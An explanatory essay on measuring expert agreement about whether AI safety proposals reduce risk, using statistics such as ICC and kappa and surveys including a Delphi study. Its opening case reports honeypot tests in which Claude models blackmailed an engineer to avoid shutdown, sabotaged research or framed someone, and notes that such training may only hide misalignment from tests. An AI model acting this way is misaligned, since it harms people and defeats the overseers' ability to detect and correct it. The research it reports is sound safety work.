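# How reliable are expert judgments that an AI safety proposal reduces risk?

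## What is being judged, and how is agreement measured?

An AI safety proposal is any plan that its supporters expect to lower the risk from artificial intelligence. It can be technical, such as a new way of training a model, or it can be a law or a company practice, such as a test that every model must pass before release. AI companies, research funders and governments have to choose among these proposals, and they mostly do so by asking experts. They can't test a proposal the way a drug company tests a drug, by comparing many cases with and without it, because the next twenty years will happen only once.

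Assessments of AI safety proposals rely on expert opinion where other fields would use measurement. Two experts may give the same proposal opposite ratings, one expert may answer the same question differently a month later, and a whole panel may agree and be wrong. Psychologists, statisticians and doctors studied such failures long before there were AI safety proposals, and most of the tools for measuring agreement come from them. Those tools require a clear question, but "does this proposal reduce risk?" combines several questions.

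### Four questions about one proposal

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a useful case in May 2026. Earlier tests had put AI models into fictional dilemmas where the model could reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Researchers call this kind of test a honeypot. An obvious remedy is to train the model on many more such dilemmas, with examples in which the AI refuses to do the wrong thing. This is an alignment proposal, a safety proposal that aims to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

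In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of good behaviour in dilemmas much like those it would be tested on. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypot tests (blackmail, sabotaging research, framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

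Suppose a funder now asks an expert for a verdict on this training method. The expert could be answering any of these:

1. Should anyone do it?
2. Would it change the behaviour that the developers measure?
3. Would it lower the probability of serious harm?
4. Would it still lower that probability after side effects?

Dilemma training improved the measured behaviour, and the evidence for this is about as clean as evidence in this field gets. Whether it reduces the risk of serious harm is less clear. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit, using situations unlike the training data, and found no improvement from the training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, adds two reasons for caution about using blackmail scores to draw conclusions about catastrophic risk. Models at the time were not capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to pose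 a catastrophic risk, and the company's audits could not rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

The side effect is that once a model has learned to pass the honeypots, they no longer flag it, even if it would still misbehave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect. An expert could therefore think that the method has a small direct benefit but raises the risk overall, because the developers lose a warning sign.

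Whether anyone should train a model this way depends on all of this and also on cost, values and the available alternatives. The same researchers tried one alternative, training the model on conversations in which a human user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This gave the same improvement on the honeypots with one twenty-eighth of the data, and a better result on an older version of the audit. A reviewer who knew this could consistently say that the original method works and that nobody should use it. Another reviewer might approve of training directly on a test when the problem is narrow, such as one particular trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Kutasov and colleagues also think that is sensible.

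If four reviewers each answer a different question from the list, their yes-or-no answers will conflict even though they believe the same things about the method. Any measure of their disagreement would then mostly reflect how vague the question they were asked was.

### Risk reduction is a difference between two probabilities

The questions about serious harm have a natural numerical form. Call the probability of the harm if nobody carries out the proposal $p_0$. This is the baseline risk. Call the probability if someone does carry it out $p_1$. The risk reduction is

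$$p_0 - p_1,$$

which one can state in percentage points or as a share of the baseline, $(p_0 - p_1)/p_0$. It can be negative, when the side effects outweigh the benefit. To make the numbers mean anything, the person asking also has to fix the harm, the date by which it would occur, and what counts as carrying the proposal out.

The same two experts can agree perfectly or disagree widely, depending on whether their judgments are expressed in points or shares. The example below uses three invented experts judging one proposal.

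| Expert | Risk without the proposal | Risk with the proposal | Reduction in percentage points | Reduction as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 10 | 50% |
| B | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 50% |
| C | 20% | 19.9% | 0.1 | 0.5% |

A and B both think the proposal halves the risk, but their estimates of the reduction in percentage points differ by a factor of 100, only because they disagree about how dangerous AI is to begin with. C thinks AI is as dangerous as A does and that the proposal is nearly useless, but gives the same percentage-point estimate as B. Which experts appear to agree therefore depends on whether a survey asks for the reduction in percentage points, where B and C match, or as a share of the risk, where A and B match.

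Which number to ask for depends on the decision. The shares are enough for choosing between two mitigations (measures meant to make a harm less likely or less severe) that cost the same and address the same harm, since each expert's baseline is the same for both. A funder needs the percentage points to decide whether a mitigation is worth its cost, or whether the money would do more good against some other danger, and disagreement about the baseline fully affects those figures. The safest course is to collect both probabilities and do the subtraction afterwards.

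### Why two conditional forecasts do not give the effect of a policy

A conditional forecast is a forecast made on the assumption that some stated event occurs. It can be misleading to collect these forecasts in the way that seems natural, which is to ask an expert for one assuming that the proposal goes ahead and another assuming that it does not.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses an example from the COVID-19 pandemic to show how conditional forecasts can misrepresent a forecaster's view of a policy's effect. A forecaster is asked how many Americans will die if the government mandates face masks for at least three months, and how many will die if it does not. The forecaster may be convinced that a mandate saves lives and still give the higher number for the case with the mandate. Deaths increase support for mandates, so a mandate is more likely when deaths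 are high, and learning that the government has imposed one is evidence that the epidemic is severe.

To illustrate how large the distortion can be, suppose a severe epidemic and a mild one are equally likely, and a mandate cuts deaths by a fifth in either case.

| | Severe epidemic | Mild epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without a mandate | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 400,000 | 80,000 |
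| Chance that the government imposes a mandate | 80% | 20% |

If there is a mandate, the epidemic is probably the severe one, and the forecaster should expect 0.8 × 400,000 + 0.2 × 80,000 = 336,000 deaths. If there isn't, the epidemic is probably mild, and the forecaster should expect 0.2 × 500,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 180,000. The difference makes the mandate appear to cause 156,000 deaths, when it actually saves 60,000 lives, averaged over the two epidemics.

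The difference between 336,000 and 180,000 reflects the conditional reading of the question, and both forecasts are correct answers to the question as the forecaster understood it. The 60,000 reflects the causal reading, which is the one a decision-maker wants. The same confusion can arise with AI proposals. A parliament is more likely to halt the training of large models after a frightening accident, so even someone who thinks halts work could assign a higher probability to catastrophe given a halt than given no halt. The error can also make a proposal look more effective than it is. If only careful companies adopt a safety method, catastrophe is less likely at companies that use it, partly because those companies are more careful in general. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, used the mask example to argue against conditional prediction markets, in which people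 bet on what will happen if a condition is met.

The remedy that Karger and colleagues propose is to take the politics out of the question. The forecaster gives the probability of the outcome as things stand, and then the probability assuming that the authorities implement the policy immediately, with everything else held equal in the short run. There is no longer any reason to ask what sort of world would bring the policy about. They illustrate this with the chance that a pandemic kills more than a million people in 2023, first as it stands and then supposing that the United States at once doubles its funding for the World Health Organization. (Their paper is mainly about reciprocal scoring, a way of rewarding forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, extend to measures against risks to human survival.)

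The word "immediately" makes the forecasters' task simpler. If someone in March 2020 had asked about a mask mandate starting in March 2021, forecasters would have had to imagine every state the epidemic might be in a year later, estimate the mandate's effect in each, and average the estimates. This difficulty is severe for questions about AI policies that would start "by 2030".

Karger and colleagues point out a smaller problem with the first of the two forecasts in a footnote. The probability of harm "as things stand" already includes some chance that the policy is adopted anyway. Suppose an expert thinks that a proposal would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, and that it has a 40% chance of adoption regardless. If later adoption works as well as immediate adoption, the expert's "as things stand" forecast is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%, which is only 6 points above the forecast with the proposal.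 A second expert who has the same opinion of the proposal but is 90% sure it will be adopted reports 11%, a difference of 1 point. The experts seem to disagree about safety when they disagree only about the politics of adoption. Karger and colleagues' solution is to ask a further question that assumes no immediate implementation. This is close to the baseline $p_0$ defined above, which also rules out later adoption.

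"All else equal" is itself ambiguous. A law that appears overnight, without the public support that normally produces one, might go unenforced. Experts have to decide for themselves how much of the usual context to assume, and they may decide differently. Still, this ambiguity is much smaller than the one that "all else equal" replaces.

### Reliability, validity and calibration

With a clear question in hand, one can ask how good the answers are. Three different properties go by the name of "good" here.

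Reliability is how consistently the same question gets the same answer from other experts, another panel, or the same expert later. Validity is how correct the answers are. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens.

A judgment can easily be reliable without being valid. The members of a panel might read the honeypot scores from the Claude experiment, skip the audit, and all conclude that dilemma training removes most of the risk. A second panel that read the scores and skipped the audit would conclude the same. The judgment would be reliable, but the audit gives a strong reason to doubt that it is valid. A judgment can also be calibrated without being very useful. Someone who knows that one in ten mitigations of a certain type succeeds,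 and gives each a 10% chance, is perfectly calibrated, but those estimates don't help in choosing between the mitigations.

Of these, reliability is the only one that researchers can measure directly today for AI risk. Measuring validity requires a known answer, and measuring calibration requires many events with known outcomes. A risk reduction is the difference between the risk with a proposal and the risk without it, and only one of those situations will ever occur. Medicine has the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) point out that when a doctor judges one treatment likelier to work than another, there is often no way to test what the other would have done for that patient. They distinguish such predictions, which aim at a true value, from evaluative judgments, such as a judge's choice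 of a prison sentence, which have no true value. "Should anyone do it?" is partly an evaluative judgment, so two experts who disagree on it may not be aiming at the same target.

Disagreement about a prediction is evidence of error, even when nobody knows the truth. If one expert says that a proposal lowers the risk by 10 points and another says 0.1, at least one of them is far off. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variability in judgments that ought to be the same, as when two doctors give different diagnoses to identical patients. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* summarizes their view as being that noise shows there is error, but a lack of noise does not show that judgments are free of it.

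A short equation lies behind this, which Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, set out for cancer doctors:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2.$$

Bias is the average error, which all the judges share. Noise is the spread of the errors around that average. Suppose a proposal actually lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. One panel's estimates average 8 points with a standard deviation of 1, so their mean squared error is 6² + 1² = 37. A second panel's estimates average 2 points with a standard deviation of 4, so their mean squared error is 0² + 4² = 16. Someone who could see only the spread of the estimates would trust the first panel more, even though its error is larger.

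### Putting a number on agreement

Research on expert judgment often uses two statistics to measure agreement. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for scores on a numerical scale, and kappa is for categories such as yes and no. One small table can illustrate both. In it, two invented experts score six proposals from 0 (useless) to 10 (excellent).

| Proposal | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
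| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The experts see the proposals in nearly the same order, but B is harsher, by 2 points on average. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe each score in such a table as a sum:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + v_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $r_i$ is how far proposal $i$ really stands above or below it, $c_j$ is the general leniency or harshness of expert $j$, and $v_{ij}$ is whatever remains. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from the $r_i$, that is, from differences between the proposals:

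$$\text{ICC (absolute agreement)} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2}.$$

For the table, the standard variance estimates are 7.1 for the proposals, 1.93 for harshness and 0.4 for the remainder, so the ICC is 7.1 / 9.43 = 0.75. A second version leaves $\sigma_c^2$ out of the denominator, which gives 7.1 / 7.5 = 0.95. It measures only consistency, meaning whether the experts keep the proposals in the same order and the same distance apart. A funder with money for the best two proposals can tolerate B's harshness and should use the second number. The first number is relevant if the rule is to fund everything that scores 5 or more. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both whenever raters differ systematically. They note that people often regard values above 0.8 or 0.9 as good or excellent, though what is good enough depends on the use.

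The ICC is often misread because it depends on how much the proposals differ, as well as on how carefully the experts judge. Suppose a funder screens out the weak proposals first, so that the variance among the rest is only 0.4, and the experts judge exactly as before. Consistency then drops from 0.95 to 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The experts' assessments are as close to each other as before, but the proposals differ less. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, use "agreement" for how close the assessments are and "reliability" for how well they distinguish between the cases in a particular population.

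Now apply the funding rule to the table. A says yes to proposals 1 to 4, and B says yes only to 1 and 2. They agree on four of six, or 67%. Some of that agreement would occur even if both were guessing. A says yes two-thirds of the time and B one-third, so two people who tossed coins with those odds would agree on (2/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 44% of the proposals. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

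$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.67 - 0.44}{1 - 0.44} = 0.40,$$

with $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. So two experts who rank proposals almost identically, with a consistency of 0.95, get a kappa of 0.40 on the decision that follows, because the cut-off falls just where B's harshness matters. Anyone who reads that "experts agreed" or "experts disagreed" about a set of proposals needs to know which of these numbers lies behind the statement.

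Vanbelle and colleagues give a medical example. Two obstetricians each sorted 20 recordings of fetal heartbeats into normal and abnormal, and they agreed on 17, or 85%. One called 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so they would be expected to agree 52% of the time by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of 0.69. This correction matters most when one answer is rare. Two reviewers who each reject 95% of proposals at random would be expected to agree 90.5% of the time, with a kappa of zero. Vanbelle and colleagues advise separately checking how often raters agree on positive verdicts when those verdicts are rare.

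Kappa also has critics. The version above, Cohen's kappa, relies on one assumption about how raters guess, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes how an alternative with a different assumption has become more popular in recent years. The choice makes little difference for the obstetricians, since three common definitions of chance give 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68.

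### Three kinds of noise

An ICC of 0.5 means that half the variance is unwanted. Kahneman and colleagues distinguish three causes of unwanted variance, which need different remedies and which the ICC doesn't separate.

Level noise is the difference between judges in general severity, such as expert B's habit of scoring 2 points below expert A. It does little damage when every expert scores every proposal, because the ranking stays the same, but it does a lot when different experts score different proposals, because a proposal's score then depends on how harsh its reviewers are.

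Stable pattern noise comes from a judge's particular tastes. One expert may always give higher scores to proposals that contain a mathematical proof, while another gives monitoring schemes lower scores after seeing three of them fail, even though the two experts' average scores may be identical. Dlugos and colleagues give the example of a doctor who once missed a serious diagnosis in a farmer and has sent every farmer with chest pain for a heart scan ever since.

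Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgments from one occasion to the next, because of mood, fatigue or the time of day. In the same clinic, a doctor who is running late may tell the last patient that it is only a muscle strain. This variation can be large among trained professionals. In a study that Dlugos and colleagues review, Rutkow and colleagues asked surgeons for their opinion on 19 test cases and later asked again. In 12 of the 19 cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed. The surgeons also differed from one another, with more than 90% agreeing on only 5 of the cases.

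Wahid and colleagues combine the three in a second equation. The square of the total noise equals the square of the level noise plus the square of the pattern noise, where pattern noise includes both stable tastes and occasion noise. In the table of six proposals, level noise is 1.93 and pattern noise is 0.4, so more than four-fifths of the unwanted variance comes from one expert scoring more harshly than the other. To separate taste from mood in the remaining 0.4, both experts would have to score the proposals a second time. Most panels ask each expert only once, so they cannot separate the two.

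Human judgment also affects the tests that experts rely on. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found level and pattern noise in the human-supplied answer keys of two AI benchmarks. The noise was enough to shift the measured performance of systems like ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins. So the "measured behaviour" in the second of the four questions may depend partly on who supplied the answer key.

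### What averaging removes and what it leaves

The standard cure for noise is to ask more people and take the mean. How much this helps follows from the variances. Take a single judge with reliability

$$r = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2},$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ now stands for all the unwanted variance. Averaging over $k$ judges leaves the differences between the proposals alone and, if the judges err independently, divides the unwanted variance by $k$. Put $\sigma_v^2/k$ in place of $\sigma_v^2$, rearrange, and the reliability of the average is

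$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k - 1)\,r}.$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a longer exam would be. $r_k$ is also the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of $k$ judges from the same pool, so it can be used to judge whether a second panel would repeat the first one's verdict.

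A single judge's reliability could plausibly be as low as 0.25. In an interview, McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Olivier Sibony said that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating relates to actual performance and the rest is noise. Four judges who each have a reliability of 0.25 have a combined reliability of 4 × 0.25 / (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 0.57. Reaching 0.80 takes 12 judges, and reaching 0.90 takes 27. Each extra judge improves reliability less than the one before, which matters when the pool of people who understand a technical proposal may be a few dozen.

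All this depends on the judges making independent errors. In the same interview, Kahneman and Sibony advise collecting judgments separately before any discussion, because people drift towards the view of whoever speaks first, particularly if that person is the boss. If twelve judges discuss the question first, their opinions may contain little more information than two or three independent ones, and will look more reliable than they are.

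Averaging does not reduce errors that the judges share. In the earlier example, the proposal really lowers the risk by 2 points. Averaging the estimates of twelve members of the quarrelsome panel cuts the expected squared error from 16 for a single member to 16 / 12, or about 1.3. For the harmonious panel, it falls only from 37 to 36 + 1/12, or about 36.1, because the 36 comes from an error that all its members share.

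Neither the Spearman–Brown formula nor the ICC reveals mistakes that reviewers share. The model behind them defines a proposal's "true score" as the average score that a very large number of such reviewers would give it. If every reviewer is a little too impressed by fluent writing, fluent proposals have higher true scores, so the shared mistake counts as a real difference between proposals and raises the reliability. In the case of the Claude training, a thousand reviewers who had all read the honeypot scores and skipped the audit could reach a reliability close to 1, but adding another reviewer who had done the same would only repeat their mistake.

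## What have surveys found about measures to reduce AI risk?

Surveyed experts generally expect measures against AI risk to help, but it is far less clear how much help they expect and from which measures. Some surveys asked only whether companies should adopt a measure, or whether it would work at all. The largest survey discussed here asked for numerical estimates but didn't specify the measures, so the experts had to imagine them.

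### Surveys that asked whether a measure helps

In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on good practice at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They asked the first of the four questions, whether a practice should be adopted, so an expert could say yes without expecting it to reduce risk much. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues called this survey the only earlier study of expert consensus on AI safety practices, but objected that it dealt with AGI broadly instead of with specific risks and collected ratings without the reasoning behind them.

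Their own survey addressed the third question, whether a measure would lower the probability of serious harm. They approached 303 experts, and 76 answered. Each rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that each of 27 measures developers of large AI models could adopt would effectively reduce each of four risks. The risks, taken from the European Union's AI Act, were disruption of critical sectors such as digital infrastructure; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; and harmful bias. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks for each of six measures.

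| Mitigation | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70% | 86% |
| Audits by outsiders before release | 62% | 87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
| Filtering what goes into and comes out of the model | 51% | 84% |
| Risk limits set by a third party that force a halt | 51% | 78% |

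Some of these majorities are weaker than they look. When 62% of experts agree that audits would work, two experts chosen at random give the same verdict (agree or not) only 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²), close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. When 91% agree, two experts give the same verdict 84% of the time.

The scale also doesn't measure the size of the effect. An expert who thinks audits would halve a risk and one who thinks they would cut it by 2% can both tick "agree", depending on what each takes "effectively" to mean. So even if every expert agreed, a funder couldn't tell from the answers whether audits are worth their cost.

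The choice of measures also pushed the answers upwards. Uuk and colleagues picked measures that could plausibly reduce risk and that experts had already recommended, then refined the list after a workshop where 15 people rated an earlier set of 37. Choosing measures this way makes sense for advising regulators, but if the list contains none that its compilers expected to fail, it cannot show whether the panel would have spotted one. It also reduces the real differences between the measures, which makes it harder for experts to agree on a ranking, as in the earlier example of a funder who screens out the weak proposals first.

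The researchers told participants to assume that each measure was a legal requirement, well executed, and overseen by a competent regulator. This usefully removes disagreement about politics, but it means the answers describe measures under ideal conditions. Several participants said that the value of a pre-release risk assessment depends heavily on who carries it out, since a company assessing its own model has a reason to favour releasing it. An expert who believed this could still rate the measure highly, because participants had been told to assume the assessment would be done well.

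Each expert also picked the ten measures that they thought would reduce the risks most in combination. Almost two-thirds included outside audits. A ban on high-stakes uses of a model ranked higher in these combinations than on its own, while access for vetted outside researchers ranked lower. The two rankings are consistent, because a measure's effectiveness depends on what else is in place. Two measures that catch the same problem reduce risk by less than the sum of their separate effects, and a ban may need other measures to enforce it.

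Small panels also make it hard to estimate what experts as a group think. When the forecasting platform Metaculus held a workshop in 2023, only five or six people answered each question. If an organiser draws six people at random from a larger pool of experts, each has an even chance of giving an answer above the pool's median, so all six fall on the same side of it about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). A range with at least a 95% chance of containing the pool's median therefore has to run from the lowest answer to the highest. With five people, even that range misses the median about 6% of the time.

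### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, did ask experts for probabilities. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The core team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, from 37 countries, 214 completed all three.

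The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk they rated, experts considered the next five years and divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

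Experts estimated risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their current activities but add no further measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The difference between the two answers is an estimate of risk reduction, which again addresses the third question, but for an unnamed package of measures. Saeri and colleagues did not examine the costs or side effects of mitigations, which the fourth question would require.

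Average severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The chance of catastrophe also fell. The table shows five of the risks; the shares are approximate because they come from rounded figures.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI that can deceive people, design weapons or copy itself) | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
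| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Misalignment (AI that acts against human goals) | 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing each other) | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |

Even with mitigations, the panel on average gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The average was above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralization of power.

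### Why the fall does not show which measures work

The study can't show where mitigation works best, for several reasons, most of which its designers acknowledge. Readers could easily take the table as a guide to this anyway, because the *AI Priority Risk View* on MIT's website ranks the risks by how much mitigations reduce their average severity.

One reason is that nobody knows which measures the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the scenario description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP to be spent on safety, would bias estimates towards it. They also did not want to impose a policy forecast that experts might reasonably reject. In a pilot with six people, the phrase "pragmatic mitigations" suggested realistic, near-term measures, as intended. But they accept that experts may have imagined different sets of measures,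 and that this adds noise to the comparison.

The experts' written comments show how much those packages could differ. On discrimination, one expert thought of audits for bias, more diverse training data and human oversight, and expected these to help somewhat. Another was thinking mainly of governments that deliberately use AI to discriminate, where an audit would do little. On false information, one expert could not think of any intervention that was both cost-effective and large enough to matter. Another argued that some states depend on false information and so would never give companies an incentive to tackle it. The scenario had asked experts to assume that the mitigations would be carried out, but this expert was questioning whether they would be. An expert who reasons this way will report a small effect for a package that might work very well if adopted.

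The scenario's wording also partly implies the result. A measure with no effect cannot be cost-effective, so an expert who takes the description literally has to lower their risk estimate at least a little. The fall was significant for all 24 risks in statistical tests on each expert's pair of answers, which rules out chance as the explanation, but the experts may still have been mostly agreeing with the premise. The same may apply to the largest share in the table, the 58% for competitive dynamics, because a world in which companies and governments all make sensible efforts on safety already has less reckless racing.

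The size of a fall in percentage points also depends on the baseline. A package that removed 45% of every risk would take 9 points off a risk of 20% but only 4.5 points off a risk of 10%. The largest falls in points were among risks with high baselines. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, that measures against them may already be under way, or that high estimates have more room to fall. The study's design makes it impossible to separate these explanations. Measuring each fall as a share of its baseline removes the effect of having more room to fall, and by that measure most of the risks in the table look much alike. This could be because many experts applied a general discount for "some mitigation" without thinking about particular measures, or because mitigation really is about equally effective everywhere.

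The average on the five-point scale also doesn't show whether a catastrophe has become less likely. A fall of 0.44 points, the median across the 24 risks, could come from moving 11 percentage points of probability from catastrophic to negligible harm (0.11 × 4 = 0.44), or from moving 44 percentage points from substantial harm (up to 99 deaths, say) to minor harm (0.44 × 1 = 0.44). Only the first change reduces the chance of catastrophe, so that chance is the better figure for anyone worried about the worst outcomes.

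Some experts were also unsure what to count as harm. One asked whether the survey meant absolute harm or the difference between a world with AI and a world without it. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. If those patients' insurance would not have paid for a better test anyway, the expert could not tell how many of the resulting deaths to blame on the formula. Experts who settle this differently will report different severities, and probably different reductions.

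### Where the panel disagreed most

The confidence intervals in the table show how precisely the study estimated each average, not how widely the experts' answers varied. For dangerous capabilities, the mean is 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. With the 120 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation between experts of roughly 27 percentage points, which is larger than the mean. Since nobody can answer below zero, many of the experts must have given figures far below 21.5% while a minority gave very high ones. The same calculation for weapons and cyberattacks, with 84 experts, gives a standard deviation of about 29 points.

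Saeri and colleagues found that most experts rated the typical harm from AI as roughly "substantial", and that their disagreement about severity was largest over how much probability to give to catastrophe. This disagreement was greater for misalignment, dangerous capabilities, centralization of power and the welfare of AI systems, which have no history to supply a starting rate, than for risks with precedents, such as cybercrime. The probability of catastrophe matters most for judging a measure against it, because it limits how much the measure can reduce the risk, so an expert who gives misalignment a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe can't credit any measure with a reduction of 8 percentage points.

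The study also asked how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. On these questions, experts agreed most at the extremes, reaching consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap may come from the definition of consensus, which required at least 90% of the answers to lie within one point of the median and more than 60% to lie exactly on it (the supplement says more than 50%). When the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of the answers must be 5, so the item is already close to meeting the second condition. No such minimum applies when the median is 3. The first condition, however, is harder to meet at a median of 5, because only two of the five possible answers are within a point of 5, while three are within a point of 3.

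The make-up of the panel also affects the size of the estimated reductions. Of the 826 invited people whose responses the team could track, 163 (20%) took part. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and that specialists may worry most about their own specialty. If so, the baseline risk estimates are too high, and so are the percentage-point reductions, even if every expert is right about the share of the risk that mitigation removes.

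### A study that named the measures

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July, reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey on how large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025). The respondents were 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. They all estimated the chance that in 2028 a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people.

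According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put this chance at 0.3% as things stood. Participants then had to assume that AI had made half of all non-experts able to synthesize a living influenza virus. This raised the median expert's figure to 1.25%. Finally they had to assume that two sets of safeguards were in place as well:

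- AI companies keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody can download one and remove its protections, and they guard against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into giving help that it should refuse.
- Major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar molecules to check who their customers are and what they order.

With both measures in place, the median fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, a drop of 68%. That is almost back to where the risk was before the assumed advance in AI. The superforecasters also thought the measures could reduce the risk substantially.

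This is also the third question, but here it concerns a policy specific enough to be written into law. Experts who disagree about the value of DNA screening are at least judging the same policy. The harm is also narrower, with one kind of event, one threshold and one year, so experts are less likely to picture different catastrophes.

The 0.85-point reduction applies to a world in which AI already enables half of all non-experts to synthesize influenza. The experts put the total risk at the time of the survey at only 0.3%, so the same safeguards could not have reduced it by 0.85 points. The 0.4% estimate also assumes both sets of measures, so a government that can require DNA screening but has no power over AI companies can't use it to determine the effect of screening alone.

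Asking for a probability "conditional on" a law can also lead to the error in the face-mask example. The scenario specifies what AI can do, which removes one large source of that error, but it doesn't specify why governments acted, and they could have been responding to a frightening attack.

### A difference between medians

The median risk estimates before and after the safeguards, 1.25% and 0.4%, may come from different experts, so the difference of 0.85 percentage points doesn't show how much risk the typical expert thinks the safeguards remove.

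Here are two invented panels of three experts each. In both, the median is 1.25% without the safeguards and 0.4% with them.

| Panel | Expert | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| 1 | B | 1.25% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| 1 | C | 5% | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| 2 | D | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| 2 | E | 1.25% | 0.1% | 1.15 |
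| 2 | F | 3% | 0.4% | 2.6 |

The median reduction among the experts is 0.1 points in panel 1 and 1.15 points in panel 2. In panel 1, two of the three experts think the safeguards do very little, and the group median drops because expert C moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The two panels would look the same in a report that gave only the group medians.

Averages don't have this problem, because the average of the differences always equals the difference of the averages. However, a few high answers can dominate an average. In panel 1, the average reduction is 1.7 points, nearly all of it due to C. It is better to calculate each expert's own reduction, then publish the median and spread of those reductions. The tests in the Delphi study used each expert's own pair of answers, and Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone can calculate the individual reductions.

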